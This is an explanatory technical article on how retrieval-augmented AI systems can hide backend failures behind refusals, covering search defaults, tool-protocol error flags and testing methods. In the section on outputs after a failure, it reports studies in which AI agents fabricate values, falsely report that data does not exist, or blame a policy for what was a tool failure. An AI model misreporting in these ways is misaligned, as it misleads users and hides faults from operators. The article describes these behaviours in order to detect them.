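# Detecting silent component failures in retrieval-augmented AI systems

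## How a retrieval system can refuse for two different reasons

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions from passages that a search component fetches for each one. According to *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025), RAG has become the dominant approach where answers must draw on knowledge outside the model's training data. Internal company policies are a typical example of such knowledge. The *backend* is the index, database, service or API (an interface through which one program calls another) that supplies the model with passages or other lookup results, such as an account balance.

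A RAG system should decline when the evidence is missing. A *refusal* is any response that declines to give the requested answer, whether for lack of evidence or because of a policy. An *abstention* is a refusal whose stated reason is that the evidence does not support an answer. A refusal is *sound* if its stated reason is true and the system's components work. The second condition matters because a system with a broken backend may decline in the same words as a working one. The user then gives up on a question that the documents could have answered, and the operator, the team that runs the system, sees a cautious refusal in the logs and has no reason to look for a fault.

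### From question to answer

Suppose an employee types "What is our refund period for enterprise customers?" into a company assistant. Earlier, software split the company's documents into short passages, or chunks. Azure OpenAI On Your Data, a Microsoft service close to retirement, split documents into chunks of 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) by default, according to Microsoft's *Troubleshooting and best practices for Azure OpenAI On Your Data (classic)*. A separate model then turned each chunk into an *embedding*, a list of numbers computed so that texts of similar meaning get similar lists. The embeddings and the text went into an *index*, a data structure that lets a search find matching entries without reading the whole collection.

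Microsoft's design handles an incoming question in six steps. First, a model turns the question and the conversation so far into one or more search queries, such as "enterprise refund policy" and "refund period business customers". The search then fetches candidate chunks. It can look for the chunks whose embeddings are nearest to the query's, or score chunks by the words they share with the query. Many systems do both. Next, a filter drops chunks that score below a relevance threshold. Other systems also filter on document labels, such as customer type. A reranker reorders the remaining chunks, and the software adds the best few to the prompt with the question and the operator's instructions. Finally, the model writes the answer, such as "45 days", with a citation to the sales handbook. Microsoft's current product runs several subqueries in parallel, reranks the results of each and merges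 the best, so the basic sequence has changed little.

The search step usually returns a fixed number of passages, the *top-k*, that score higher than the rest of the index, even if none of them is relevant. If no document mentions enterprise refunds, for example, the search still returns five or ten passages, perhaps on consumer refunds or enterprise onboarding. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) points out that a failed search therefore looks the same to the model as a successful one.

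Any of these steps can lose the right chunk while every component runs normally. Leung and colleagues built a pipeline of this kind and sorted its errors into sixteen types. In one example, the software had cut a document just after the sentence that named a company's online booking platform, and the system replied that the platform "is not specified". In another, the search found the chunk with a defendant's eight-year sentence, but the reranker placed it below the cut-off. The system replied that the context did not mention the eight-year sentence, and named the wrong defendant as the one with the longer sentence.

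In many newer systems, the model decides when to search. It emits a *tool call*, which is a function name with arguments, such as `search_policies("enterprise refund period")`. The surrounding software runs the call and returns the result, or payload, to the model as text. If the backend is reached over a network, its reply also carries an *HTTP status*, a three-digit code for the outcome of the request. Mozilla's *HTTP response status codes* lists 200 to 299 for success, 400 to 499 for errors on the caller's side and 500 to 599 for errors on the server's. IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Status Code Registry* includes 429 (too many requests), 503 (service unavailable) and 504 (gateway timeout).

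A success code shows only that the request was completed, so a component can return one even when its content is empty, partial or wrong for the request. This is a *silent failure*. In a *signalled failure*, the component's response indicates that the call did not succeed. Most of the later cases depend on this distinction.

### One sentence, two causes

Suppose first that the company never set a refund period for enterprise customers. The search returns ten chunks on related subjects, and the filter drops all ten as irrelevant. The model has been told to answer only from the supplied passages, but it receives none, so it correctly replies, "I could not find that information."

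Now suppose that the rule exists, on page 4 of the sales handbook, but the index does not respond within the time limit. To keep the chat window from crashing, a programmer wrote the connecting code to catch the timeout and pass on an empty list, which turns a signalled failure into a silent one. The model now receives exactly the same prompt as in the first case, so its reply will be the same, apart from the randomness with which models choose words. A better model would not help, because the difference between the two cases was lost in the step before the model received anything.

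Support forums contain real examples that resemble both kinds of refusal. Briggs (2024), in *Rate Limited Exceeded Azure OpenAI Standard*, asked an Azure system a question that its data set could not answer, and correctly received the stock sentence "The requested information is not available in the retrieved data". When asked a question that the index could answer, the same system returned a status 429 error rather than a refusal. Gaonkar (2025), in *Azure AI Search and Open AI not integrating*, got the same stock sentence from a set-up that sometimes worked in Microsoft's test page. The response contained empty lists of citations and search queries, so the service had probably not searched for anything. Driard (2024), in *OpenAI on your own data frequently returns "the requested information is not..."*, found that repeating a request after a few seconds sometimes produced an answer and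 sometimes the refusal, which a missing document cannot explain.

These are users' accounts without a confirmed diagnosis. The vendors' own documentation supports them, though. Microsoft lists among its common problems the case in which the information is correct and the model still replies that it "isn't present in the retrieved documents". Amazon's equivalent service has an even less informative sentence, "Sorry, I am unable to assist you with this request". AWS's *How do I troubleshoot the "Sorry, I am unable to assist you..."* gives six possible causes for it:

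- an empty storage bucket, or data that the service has not yet synchronised
- complex or unclear queries
- restrictive retrieval settings
- limitations of the model
- security filters
- unclear prompt templates

The refusal message is the same whether a content policy blocked the answer or the index is empty. In one user's bug report, *Bedrock KB RetrieveAndGenerate fails with filters applied when query decomposition is enabled*, the message appeared consistently under one combination of settings, although the user knew that matching data existed.

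### Four states of a lookup

Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, proposes that software tag every lookup with one of four statuses before the model draws any conclusion from it. Applied to the refund question, they look like this:

| State | What happened | What the system can truthfully report |
|---|---|---|
| Value found | The current handbook gives 45 days | 45 days, with the source |
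| Search succeeded and found nothing | The search ran and no indexed document covers enterprise refunds | The indexed documents contain no such rule |
| Search failed | The index timed out | The search did not work, and the answer is unknown |
| Data stale | The index still holds last year's handbook, which gives 30 days | Last year's rule was 30 days; the current one is unconfirmed |

Under Song's rule, an agent that lacks a required value must name the missing item and either abstain or pass the decision to a person. It may never convert an empty result or an error into a default such as zero or "false". Song's examples of this mistake are a planner that assumes zero capacity because a facility database timed out, and a diagnosis of "no outage" when the telemetry was unreachable. Song ran no controlled experiment, so the scheme is a design proposal, though the reasoning behind it is sound.

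Missing evidence is different from a verified negative. To state that the company has no refund period for enterprise customers, the system needs a search that ran, a query capable of matching the rule, and a source that would contain the rule if it existed. An empty result alone guarantees none of these. The rule may be in a contract template that nobody indexed, in which case the statement is false even though every component worked. Sources also differ in coverage. A bank's ledger is meant to hold every transaction, so an empty result for a valid account is good evidence that there were none. An empty result from a folder of policy documents doesn't support the same inference. Song therefore wants the system's owners to decide for each source whether an empty match counts as a negative. In *Purpose IR*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) build the distinction into a privacy system for agents,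 where a check for existence can return verified presence, verified absence or unknown.

Even when the index works, a model can conclude that something did not happen because the retrieved documents don't mention it. When Leung and colleagues asked how much a company had raised in December 2018, their system answered that the company "did not raise any funds" that month. The documents it had retrieved covered 2018 but not fundraising.

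The second and third states are hard to tell apart because an empty list can stand for either. Two experiments show this almost by accident. Both use *fault injection*, which means deliberately making a component fail in a chosen way to observe the rest of the system. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) replaces the results of business tools with payloads such as `{"status": 200, "data": []}`. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) includes a payload with the status "ok", null data and the message "Query executed, no rows returned". The experimenters know that these are failures because they caused them, but a healthy database could send the same response for an account without transactions. An agent that reports "no transactions found" has interpreted the payload in the most natural way. The interface is partly to blame because it has no separate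 way to express "searched everything and matched nothing".

When the index is working, an unfiltered top-k search over a large collection normally returns something, however irrelevant, so an empty list may mean the index has failed. If results are filtered by relevance or customer type, an empty list no longer suggests a failure, because the filter can legitimately remove every passage.

### What the user may receive after a failure

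Suppose that the search for the refund rule has failed. Six kinds of response can follow:

| Output | Example | What an operator may take it for |
|---|---|---|
| Honest failure report | "The policy search did not respond, so I cannot give you the refund period." | A fault, correctly |
| Abstention | "I could not find that information." | A sound refusal |
| False report of absence | "We have no refund period for enterprise customers." | The result of a successful search |
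| Unfaithful refusal | "I am not permitted to share enterprise terms." | An access policy at work |
| Fabrication | "The refund period is 60 days", a figure with no source | A sound answer |
| Answer from the model's memory | "30 days", a common period in the model's training data | A sound answer |

Only the honest failure report leads an operator to the fault. Of the other responses, abstention after a failure is the most awkward because its wording can be literally true. If the search returned nothing, the information is not in the retrieved documents. The refusal is still unsound because a component failed, and its text does not reveal the failure.

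A *false report of absence* is a statement that something does not exist, based on a lookup that failed or was misunderstood. Singh classes it as fabrication, and Sethi and colleagues do the same for a reply that treats missing data as zero or "none". It deserves its own name because a reviewer who scans for invented figures will miss it. It can also closely resemble an honest report. Singh accepts "I was unable to retrieve the profile" as honest but marks "there is no profile data available" as fabrication, and a hurried reader could easily miss the difference.

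An *unfaithful refusal* blames a policy, permission or capability limit when the real cause was a failed component. To identify one, a judge has to know what the tool can do. In an example from Sethi and colleagues, a bank's tool returns the garbled value "#Zx!!" for an account balance, and the model replies that it cannot access account balances. The tool's description lists that function, so the stated reason is false. Singh argues that this harms the operator as much as the user, because the log appears to show a refusal that follows policy, so the broken call goes unnoticed.

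In this scheme, fabrication includes both invented values and the garbled value presented as the balance. The scheme also has a category for hedged answers, in which the model repeats the suspect value but warns that it may be corrupt.

A correct answer from memory can completely hide a retrieval fault. A model can't reliably answer a question about an unpublished refund rule from memory, but many questions concern public facts. Chandradevan and colleagues removed the supporting passages for a set of general-knowledge questions and found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 often gave the correct answer anyway. A user would be satisfied, and a dashboard that tracks accuracy would show no problem. Someone would find the fault only by checking whether a retrieved passage supports the answer.

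### How little a single refusal reveals

A short calculation with invented numbers shows how much an operator can learn from one refusal. Suppose the system is in an outage 1% of the time and refuses 90% of questions during an outage. When the system is healthy, 10% of questions are unanswerable from its documents. It correctly refuses 80% of those and mistakenly refuses 5% of the rest.

Out of 100,000 questions spread evenly over time, 1,000 arrive during an outage and produce 900 refusals. The other 99,000 reach a healthy system. Of these, 9,900 are unanswerable and produce 7,920 refusals, and 89,100 are answerable and produce 4,455. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a given refusal comes from an outage is the outage's share of all refusals:

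P(outage | refusal) = 900 / (900 + 7,920 + 4,455) = 900 / 13,275 ≈ 6.8%

The system refuses 90% of queries during an outage and 12.5% in normal operation, but outages are so rare that they account for only about 7% of refusals. About 60% of refusals are justified, and the remaining third or so are mistakes the system makes while its backend is working.

The chance that a given refusal dates from an outage depends heavily on how often the system fails. If outages took up 10% of the time, it would rise to 44%. It would be lower for partial faults. Suppose that, instead of a full outage, a tenth of the answerable questions lose their documents for the same 1% of the time, and the system treats them like any other unanswerable question. It then refuses about 19% of questions during the fault, and the chance that a given refusal dates from that period drops to 1.5%. An operator watching the overall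 refusal rate would quickly notice a jump from 12.5% to 90%, but could mistake a rise to 19% for a change in what people ask.

### Gray failure

Large computer systems had this problem before language models did. Fault-tolerant designs often assume *fail-stop* behaviour, in which a component either works correctly or stops, so that other components can detect the failure and replace it. Silent faults violate this assumption. For example, routing protocols in a data-centre network send traffic around a switch that has crashed, but they typically keep using a switch that drops packets at random without reporting it.

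Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, drew on incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud to define the general case. In their model, an observer monitors the system's health, while applications use the system and make their own observations of its health. A system experiences *gray failure* when at least one application observes that it is unhealthy but the observer finds it healthy. A common cause is a health check that bypasses the broken part. In one type of incident, virtual machines had lost most of their network connectivity, for instance through a driver bug. The monitoring software still received their regular "alive" signals by another route and detected no problem, so recovery began only after a user complained. Seven years later, Li and Huang (2024), in *Gray Failure*, presented further Azure cases.

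A search index that passes its health check while real queries come back empty fits the definition, provided that somebody notices. In a RAG system, nobody may notice, because an employee who reads "I could not find that information" may conclude that the company has no such rule. The system then appears healthy to both the observer and the user, and the scheme of Huang and colleagues does not count this as a failure.

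They advise bringing monitoring closer to what users experience, for example with test traffic between servers that imitates ordinary use. Huang later presented Panorama, a tool that turns a system's components into observers of one another. For a RAG system, the natural test traffic is a question. A *known-answer probe* is a test question whose answer is in the index, so a working system should answer it. In the example above, a healthy system refuses only 5% of such questions, so a refusal is stronger evidence of a failure. A *knowledge-gap question* is one whose answer is verifiably absent from the index, so the system should decline to answer. Testers can create such a gap by deleting the passages that support an answer, which leaves an *index hole*.

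Detecting some faults requires a *differential test*, in which a tester changes one part of a query and compares the responses to infer how the backend handled that part. For example, the tester could search for refund rules once with the customer type set to "enterprise" and once with a type that does not exist. If both searches return the same passages, the backend probably ignored the filter, whatever status code it sent.

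## Search backends that return too little and report success

Several widely used search components can lose the passage that answers a question and still return a success status. The response may record the loss in a field that the calling application has to check, or it may not show the loss at all.

### Filters that run after the search

pgvector is an open-source extension that adds embedding search to the PostgreSQL database. Comparing a question's embedding with every row of a large table is slow, so pgvector offers approximate indexes, which examine only part of the table. One of them, HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), links each embedding to others close to it. A search follows these links towards the question's embedding and keeps a list of the nearest rows it has found. The setting `hnsw.ef_search` limits the length of this list, and its default is 40.

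If the query also contains a filter, such as "customer type = enterprise", PostgreSQL applies it only to the rows on that list. In an example from the pgvector 0.8.2 documentation, which the database company pgEdge republishes, a filter that matches 10% of the table leaves 4 of the 40 rows on average. An application that asked for ten passages gets about four, and the query completes normally.

Narrower filters can leave nothing at all. Suppose that 1% of the chunks in the company assistant's table carry the label "enterprise". The expected number of survivors is 40 × 0.01 = 0.4. If each candidate independently has a 1% chance of matching, the chance that none matches is 0.99^40, or about 67%. Raising `hnsw.ef_search` to 200 helps, though less and less as the filter narrows:

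| Share of rows that match the filter | Average survivors of 40 | Chance of an empty result | Average survivors of 200 | Chance of an empty result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 1.5% | 20 | almost 0 |
| 1% | 0.4 | 67% | 2 | 13% |
| 0.1% | 0.04 | 96% | 0.2 | 82% |

The enterprise refund rule is in the table and would pass the filter. But the index may find 40 rows closer to the question, such as refund terms for consumers, and the filter then removes them all. The model receives an empty list and abstains.

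With real data, the number of candidates that pass the filter also depends on the question. A question about enterprise refunds tends to resemble enterprise documents, so more rows pass an enterprise filter than the table shows. Fewer can pass when the filter selects German documents and the question is in English, because the 40 nearest rows may all be English.

PostgreSQL can also bypass the approximate index, find the matching rows through an ordinary index on the filter column, and compare all of them with the question, so no results are lost. According to the release announcement on PostgreSQL's website, pgvector 0.8.0 changed the estimates PostgreSQL uses to choose between these methods. Since the estimates depend on the data, the fault could appear and disappear as a table grows, without any change to the code.

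The same release introduced a more direct remedy called iterative scans. pgvector goes back to the index for more candidates until enough rows pass the filter or the scan reaches a limit, as pgEdge's *Iterative Index Scans* explains in its copy of the 0.8.5 documentation. Strict mode returns rows in exact order of distance, while relaxed mode can get the order slightly wrong but finds more of the relevant rows. *Hybrid Search Patterns with Postgres and pgvector*, from the database vendor Crunchy Data, lists the feature as off by default, so operators have to switch it on.

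Even this remedy can return nothing, because the scan has a limit. Crunchy Data's example stops after 20,000 rows. If a customer owns one chunk in 10,000, a scan of that length would find two matches on average and none in about 14% of queries, again assuming independence.

The search engine Elasticsearch handles filters differently. Its filtered embedding search returns the nearest documents that also match the filter, according to Elastic's *Search API* reference for version 8.19. A developer who knows Elasticsearch may therefore not expect pgvector to return four rows when asked for ten. A differential test would reveal the problem by running an exact search with the same filter and checking for rows that the approximate index search missed.

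### An index built with a different embedding model

Embeddings are comparable only if the same model produced them, so upgrading the model that embeds the questions without re-embedding the documents creates a mismatch. The *RAG Failure Mode Checklist* from LlamaIndex, a software library for RAG systems, lists this mismatch among the common causes of poor retrieval. The symptoms of the mismatch are a sudden drop in quality after a code change, abnormally low similarity scores for all queries, and irrelevant results for questions that used to work.

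The mismatch can produce a visible error if the two models' embeddings have different numbers of dimensions. Elasticsearch, for example, requires a query's embedding to have the same number of dimensions as those in the index. If both models produce 1,536 dimensions, the search runs normally but the distances mean little. Many systems measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for those at right angles. For random directions in 1,536 dimensions, it averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√1536, or about 0.026. Real embeddings aren't random, so this is only a rough guide, but it is consistent with LlamaIndex's description of low scores for all results.

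A system without a relevance threshold gives the language model its usual five or ten passages, which are more or less arbitrary, and the language model may abstain or build an answer from them. A system with a threshold calibrated for the old model may discard every passage and send the language model an empty list. In both cases the index passes any check of whether it responds.

A complete mismatch affects every question at once, so an operator would probably notice the jump in refusals after the upgrade. A mixed index is harder to spot. If the software embeds new documents with the new model and leaves the old ones alone, questions about recent documents still work but older documents become hard to find, as if the collection had gaps. LlamaIndex therefore advises rebuilding the entire index after a change of model and storing the model's name with the index. The application can then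 compare that name with its own setting at start-up and stop with an error if the two differ.

Deployment can cause similar failures. LlamaIndex describes services that start before indexing finishes, so users query an empty or half-built index, and environment variable changes that silently switch a system to another index. For a short time after such a release, the system may usually answer "I could not find that information" to questions that the finished index covers.

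### Partial results with a success code

Elasticsearch splits an index into *shards*, each holding some of the documents, often on different machines. A coordinating machine sends each query to all relevant shards and merges their replies. If one copy of a shard fails to respond, the coordinator tries another. If no copy is available, it returns whatever the remaining shards found, unless `allow_partial_search_results` is set to false. Elastic's current reference, *Run a search*, lists this setting as true by default, for both failures and timeouts.

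According to Elastic's *Reading and Writing documents*, from the older version 7.6, the HTTP status of such a response is still 200 OK. Two fields disclose the problem: `timed_out` and `_shards`. Suppose that the refund rule is on the one shard of five that has failed. The response would look roughly like this:

```json
{
  "timed_out": false,
  "_shards": {"total": 5, "successful": 4, "skipped": 0, "failed": 1},
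  "hits": {"total": {"value": 0, "relation": "eq"}, "hits": []}
}
```

Elasticsearch has reported the failure here. But many applications need only the list of hits, and one that copies only `hits.hits` into the prompt passes on an empty list and drops the count of failed shards, which was the only evidence that a fifth of the collection went unsearched. If the documents are spread evenly, a question that needs one chunk has a 20% chance of losing it, and one that needs two separate chunks has a 36% chance of losing at least one (1 − 0.8²).

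An application should read both `timed_out` and `_shards`. In a forum thread, *Elasticsearch inaccurate shard state when timed_out is true*, a user with 40 shards reported that `timed_out` was true and the hit count was too low, while `_shards` listed all 40 as successful. This is a single unconfirmed report. Elastic's reference is also unclear about timeouts. The entry for `allow_partial_search_results` describes partial results after a shard timeout, but the entry for `timeout` describes a failed request and an error. Operators who rely on either behaviour should test it on the version they run.

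Couchbase, another database vendor, documented a more extreme case in *Search Status Expect*, which covers the superseded version 7.2. Its full-text search returned HTTP 200 even when every partition of the index had failed. Couchbase said it did this so that applications could accept partial results, and it recommended checking the status object in the response for failures.

Elasticsearch can also return an empty result because it searched no index. Suppose an application searches the pattern `policies-*`, but an administrator has renamed the indexes so that none match. Elasticsearch then returns an empty result by default, because `allow_no_indices` is true. If the application had asked for the missing index by its exact name, Elasticsearch would have returned an error by default.

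These defaults make sense for an online shop, where showing most of the matching products is better than showing an error page. They are less suitable for RAG, because if the passage containing a rule is missing, the model may output a false claim that the rule doesn't exist. Setting `allow_partial_search_results` to false makes Elasticsearch return an error instead of partial results, but then one dead shard also blocks questions whose documents are on healthy shards. Another option is to keep the partial hits and pass the shard counts along with them, so that the application can warn that the search was incomplete.

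### Error flags in tool protocols

When a model searches through a tool, a failure report has to pass through one more layer. Many tools now connect to models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. The specification dated 28 July 2026 defines two kinds of error (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026).

A *protocol error* is a problem with the request or the server, such as an unknown tool name or a malformed request. The server returns an error message instead of a result. A *tool execution error* is a problem that occurs while the tool is running, such as a failed API call or a date in the wrong format. The server returns a result as usual, with text explaining the problem and the `isError` flag set to true.

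The type of error affects whether the model receives it. The specification recommends that the client, the application that runs the model, pass tool execution errors to the model so that it can correct its arguments and try again. Passing on protocol errors is optional. *Errors*, part of the Model Context Protocol's documentation for its TypeScript library, goes further and describes a protocol error as one "the model never sees". The specification counts server errors as protocol errors, so the model may never receive the error from a crash in the search server. The client's programmer decides what the model receives instead.

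In the Model Context Protocol, a tool execution error is a successful response, so monitoring that counts only protocol errors will miss it. The `isError` flag marks these errors, but in the protocol's PHP library it is false unless the programmer sets it (Model Context Protocol, *CallToolResult implements ResultInterface*). A tool that catches a timeout and returns an empty list therefore reports success by default.

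MCP also lets a tool declare an output schema, a formal description of the data it returns, which can make fields compulsory. A search tool could be required to return the number of shards searched, or one of the four lookup states from Song's proposal, along with its hits. A client that checks the schema would then reject a bare empty list, which would be valid if the schema only required a list.

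Anthropic's hosted web search makes this distinction already. The company's servers run the search and give the results to Claude, its language model. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the API returns status 200 even when the search fails. The outcome is in the response's `content` field:

| What happened | `content` |
|---|---|
| Search succeeded with matches | A list of results |
| Search succeeded without matches | An empty list |
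| Search failed | An error object with a code such as `too_many_requests` or `unavailable` |

This is a better interface than one where an empty list can mean either of the last two. An operator can still lose the information by monitoring only HTTP statuses, or by writing code that records "no results" in both cases. Operators won't see the failures on the invoice either, because Anthropic doesn't charge for failed searches. But failed searches do count against the operator's limit on searches per turn, so a few temporary failures can use up the limit and cause later searches to fail with a different code, `max_uses_exceeded`.

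Newer versions of the tool let Claude write code that filters the results before they enter its context. This saves tokens but adds another step where a relevant result can disappear. By default, the API response includes the results that this code has processed, but an optional setting removes them. Operators who use this setting to shorten responses lose the record they need to check what the search found.

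### Code that turns an exception into "I don't know"

A clear error signal is of no use if the application throws it away. Most programming languages report a failed operation by raising an *exception*, which stops the program unless some code catches it. In the refund example, a programmer caught a timeout and passed an empty list to the model. A blunter version of the same habit bypasses the model:

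```python
def answer(question):
    try:
        passages = index.search(question, timeout=2)
        return model.answer(question, passages)
    except Exception:
        return "I don't know."
```

The line `except Exception` catches almost any error, including a timeout, an expired password, a misspelt field name or a failure of the model's own API. The user sees the same "I don't know" in each case. If a test suite counts that response as a correct abstention, it will wrongly record these errors as the model's decisions not to answer.

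A small change still prevents a crash, but without hiding the fault:

```python
    except Exception as error:
        log.error("answer failed", exc_info=error)
        return "The search did not work, so I cannot answer this now."
```

The user now knows that a second attempt may succeed, and the log contains the cause. In an MCP tool, the equivalent change is to return the explanation with `isError` set to true. Experiments with agents examine how models respond to such a flag.

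### Microsoft's fixed fallback sentence

A standard refusal sentence can hide causes in much the same way, even if no component raises an error. In Azure OpenAI On Your Data, a setting called `inScope` tells the model by default to rely only on the supplied documents. If the right chunk goes missing anywhere earlier in the sequence, the likely result is the stock sentence that the information isn't in the retrieved documents. Microsoft's troubleshooting guide treats the message as a possible retrieval problem and goes through the stages that could be at fault. Together with the defaults in Microsoft's overview of the service, they are:

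| Stage or setting | Default | How it can hide the right chunk |
|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | Chunks of 1,024 tokens | A table breaks across chunks, or a file converted from JSON to PDF loses its structure |
| Field mapping | Depends on the index | The service reads the wrong fields of an index that the operator built elsewhere |
| Query generation | Depends on the model | A weak model writes search queries that miss the point of the question |
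| Query type | Depends on the data source | The chosen type of search is too weak for the question |
| Strictness, from 1 to 5 | 3 | The relevance filter discards the chunk |
| Number of documents | 5 | The chunk ranks sixth |

Microsoft also suggests smaller chunks, of 256 or 512 tokens, if the system often replies "I don't know" to questions that the documents should answer. But with smaller chunks, the important one can fall outside the top few results, so the operator may also have to raise the number of documents retrieved.

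The query-generation stage may explain some intermittent refusals, including cases like Driard's, where a retry after a few seconds sometimes worked. For inconsistent responses, Microsoft recommends checking whether the service generated the same search queries both times. Another possible cause is that Driard's application asked the system to find anomalies in an uploaded spreadsheet, which requires reading every row, while the service by default gives the model only the five best-matching chunks. Neither explanation has been confirmed.

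Access control is another possible cause, although Microsoft's guide to the message doesn't list it. The service can remove search results that a user's group isn't allowed to see. If it removes the only relevant chunk, the model receives no indication that the document exists.

Microsoft has stopped adding new models to On Your Data and plans to retire it on 14 October 2026, the same day as the GPT-4.1 models, which the service supports. Microsoft directs customers to a successor, Foundry IQ. Foundry IQ follows much the same sequence, so most of the causes in the table could arise there too, even if its refusals are worded differently.

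### A documented production incident

ElevenLabs' *Root Cause Analysis* (2026) is one of the few detailed accounts of a retrieval failure that a company has published. It describes an incident on the company's platform for conversational agents between 10 and 13 January 2026. A routine update triggered a rebuild of a database index. The volume of stored conversations had grown so much that the rebuild took up most of the processor time and memory on machines that also handled live RAG queries. The queries slowed down and timed out in three waves over three days. ElevenLabs first added capacity and then gave RAG queries dedicated resources, which ended the problem on 13 January.

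In some of the affected conversations, the system could not fetch the documents it needed, which led to "generic responses or conversation errors". Users could see the errors, but the generic responses suggest that some agents kept talking without their documents, so the retrieval fault looked like ordinary conversation. ElevenLabs doesn't report what those responses were, how many there were or whether any were refusals. The incident is therefore good evidence that a backend timeout can change what an agent tells users, but not that a refusal concealed a fault.

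ElevenLabs responded with more detailed alerts on processor, memory and disk use, which should warn of another overload. They would not detect a pgvector filter that leaves no rows, or an index with the wrong embeddings, because neither fault puts unusual load on the machines.

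## Commercial APIs that return nothing for a query they did not understand

One commercial API for finding business contacts can filter people by seniority and employer size. A search for `vp` at companies with 51 to 200 employees returns 28,417 records. The same search with `vice_president` returns 0. Both responses have status 200 and no error field, so an agent that uses the longer form may tell its user that companies of this size have no vice presidents.

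*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) traces the empty result to the vendor's list of accepted values, which contains `vp` but not its synonym. The API's *schema*, the machine-readable description of its parameters, declares the field as ordinary text, so no software rejects an unlisted word before the search runs. An agent can't learn the right word once and use it everywhere, because vendors accept different values. At another endpoint in the study (an address within an API that handles one kind of request), `vp` returns nothing and the value that covers vice presidents is `executive`.

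The size filter fails in another way. The vendor expects a range with a comma in it:

| Seniority | Company size | Records returned |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | no filter | 160,884 |

With a hyphen, the query returned 160,884 records, the same number as without any size filter, because the server dropped the filter and included people at companies of every size. A careful reader might be suspicious of an empty list, but probably not of this many plausible records.

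The company assistant has the same weakness if its model writes the search filters. Suppose the index labels the refund rule "enterprise" and the model filters for `customer_type = "corporate"`. The search runs, no chunk matches, and the assistant replies that it could not find the refund period.

### Comparing three calls

A single response can't show which of these things happened. Li and colleagues therefore built a differential test that sends three kinds of call to the same endpoint:

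1. a base call without the parameter under test
2. the same call with a valid value for that parameter
3. the same call with a slightly altered value, such as a synonym

The test reduces each response to a *signature*, which consists of the number of results and a fingerprint of the first five rows. Comparing the signatures gives one of five verdicts:

| Response to the altered value | Verdict | Example |
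|---|---|---|
| An error | Honest error | The API rejects `vice_president` |
| Same signature as the valid value | Normalised, which is correct behaviour | The API reads `VP` as `vp` |
| Empty, although the valid value returned rows | Silent empty | `vice_president` returns 0 |
| Same signature as the base call | Silent drop | `51-200` has no effect |
| Anything else | Silent coercion | The API reads the value as a different range |

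The altered values imitate what a language model might write. Fixed rules change `vp` to `vice_president`, `VP` or `vps`; `c_suite` to `c-suite`; and the number 3 to the text "3". One rule misspells the parameter's name instead of changing its value.

Live data makes the comparison harder because results can change between calls. One query returned 3,216,043 results and, two calls later, 3,216,042. Li and colleagues therefore sent every base call twice and used the difference to set a tolerance for each endpoint. On five endpoints, the results of the two base calls did not match at all, so the researchers discarded the 37 altered calls to those endpoints. They had already scored 17 of these as silent coercion, and keeping them would have inflated the failure rate.

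A working filter can also leave the results unchanged. If every result is already in English, for example, adding `language = en` has no effect. The researchers call such a parameter *inert* for that query, and they excluded 42 of the 135 parameters they probed for this reason. Some of the 42 may be filters that the server always discards, even when the value is valid, so the exclusion can only make the measured failure rate too low. Small result sets cause the same uncertainty. In a separate check of 19 free-text parameters, 9 seemed to have no effect, but only 2 were conclusive, both with more than 246 million rows. The other 7 had between 2 and 50 rows.

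The last control is for *throttling*, when a server turns away a caller who sends too many requests. One vendor returned a bare 400 error instead of the usual 429, which made throttling look the same as a rejection of a bad value. The researchers waited four seconds between calls and repeated every call that got a 400-range error, because throttling usually clears on a retry and a genuine rejection does not.

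### The older method behind the comparison

The comparison comes from *metamorphic testing*, a way to test programs when nobody knows the correct output. A tester can't check by hand whether YouTube returned every video that matches a search. But some relations between two searches must hold whatever the right answer is. Segura, Parejo and colleagues (2018), in *Metamorphic Testing of RESTful Web APIs*, sorted these relations into six patterns:

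| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | Sorting by date returns the same videos in another order |
| Equality | Writing out a default setting changes nothing |
| Subset | Videos within 20 km of New York are among those within 50 km |
| Disjoint | An artist's 2012 albums and 2014 albums have no item in common |
| Complete | Short, medium and long videos together make up all videos |
| Difference | Two uploads differ only in the properties that the tester changed |

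They wrote 60 such relations for Spotify and YouTube and ran 4,720 tests. The APIs violated 21 relations, which revealed 11 distinct issues. Developers or other users confirmed 10 of those issues. In one case, a YouTube search for "winter pentathlon 1949" returned 15 videos. The same search sorted by date returned none, although the response gave a total of 14. YouTube had listed the problem as a defect since 2013, and in July 2016 it marked the report "WontFix".

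The silent-drop verdict applies the equality and subset patterns, and Li and colleagues claim no novelty for it. They add software that derives the tests from the schema, whereas Segura and colleagues wrote each relation by hand, and they also ask which parameters are likely to fail. Khan, Mughees and colleagues (2026) used language models to write the relations in *Multi-Agent LLM-based Metamorphic Testing for REST APIs* and generated executable tests for two real APIs. Many of the tests stopped at crashes or at mismatches with the documentation before they could check a relation.

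Metamorphic tests can miss a fault that makes an API return nothing for every query. Most of the relations they check still hold, since an empty set is a subset of another empty set. When Segura and colleagues planted 317 faults in four student-built APIs, their tests missed 15, and 7 of these made the API return either nothing or everything regardless of the query. SilentProbe avoids the problem by excluding endpoints whose base call returns nothing. An operator would need a known-answer probe to notice this kind of outage.

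### What a schema allows software to reject

A vendor can state the limits on a parameter in the schema, as an *enumeration* (a list of the legal values), a required format or a numeric range. Software can check these limits. If the vendor instead describes the accepted values in a sentence, only the caller can act on it.

Li and colleagues measured how often vendors state parameter constraints in an API's schema and how often they state them only in prose. They examined 721,320 parameters in 2,501 API descriptions from a public directory, without calling any of the APIs. Only 7.5% of the parameters had an enumeration of allowed values, and 15.2% had any machine-checkable constraint. In 40.1% of the descriptions, at least one constraint appeared in prose but not in the schema.

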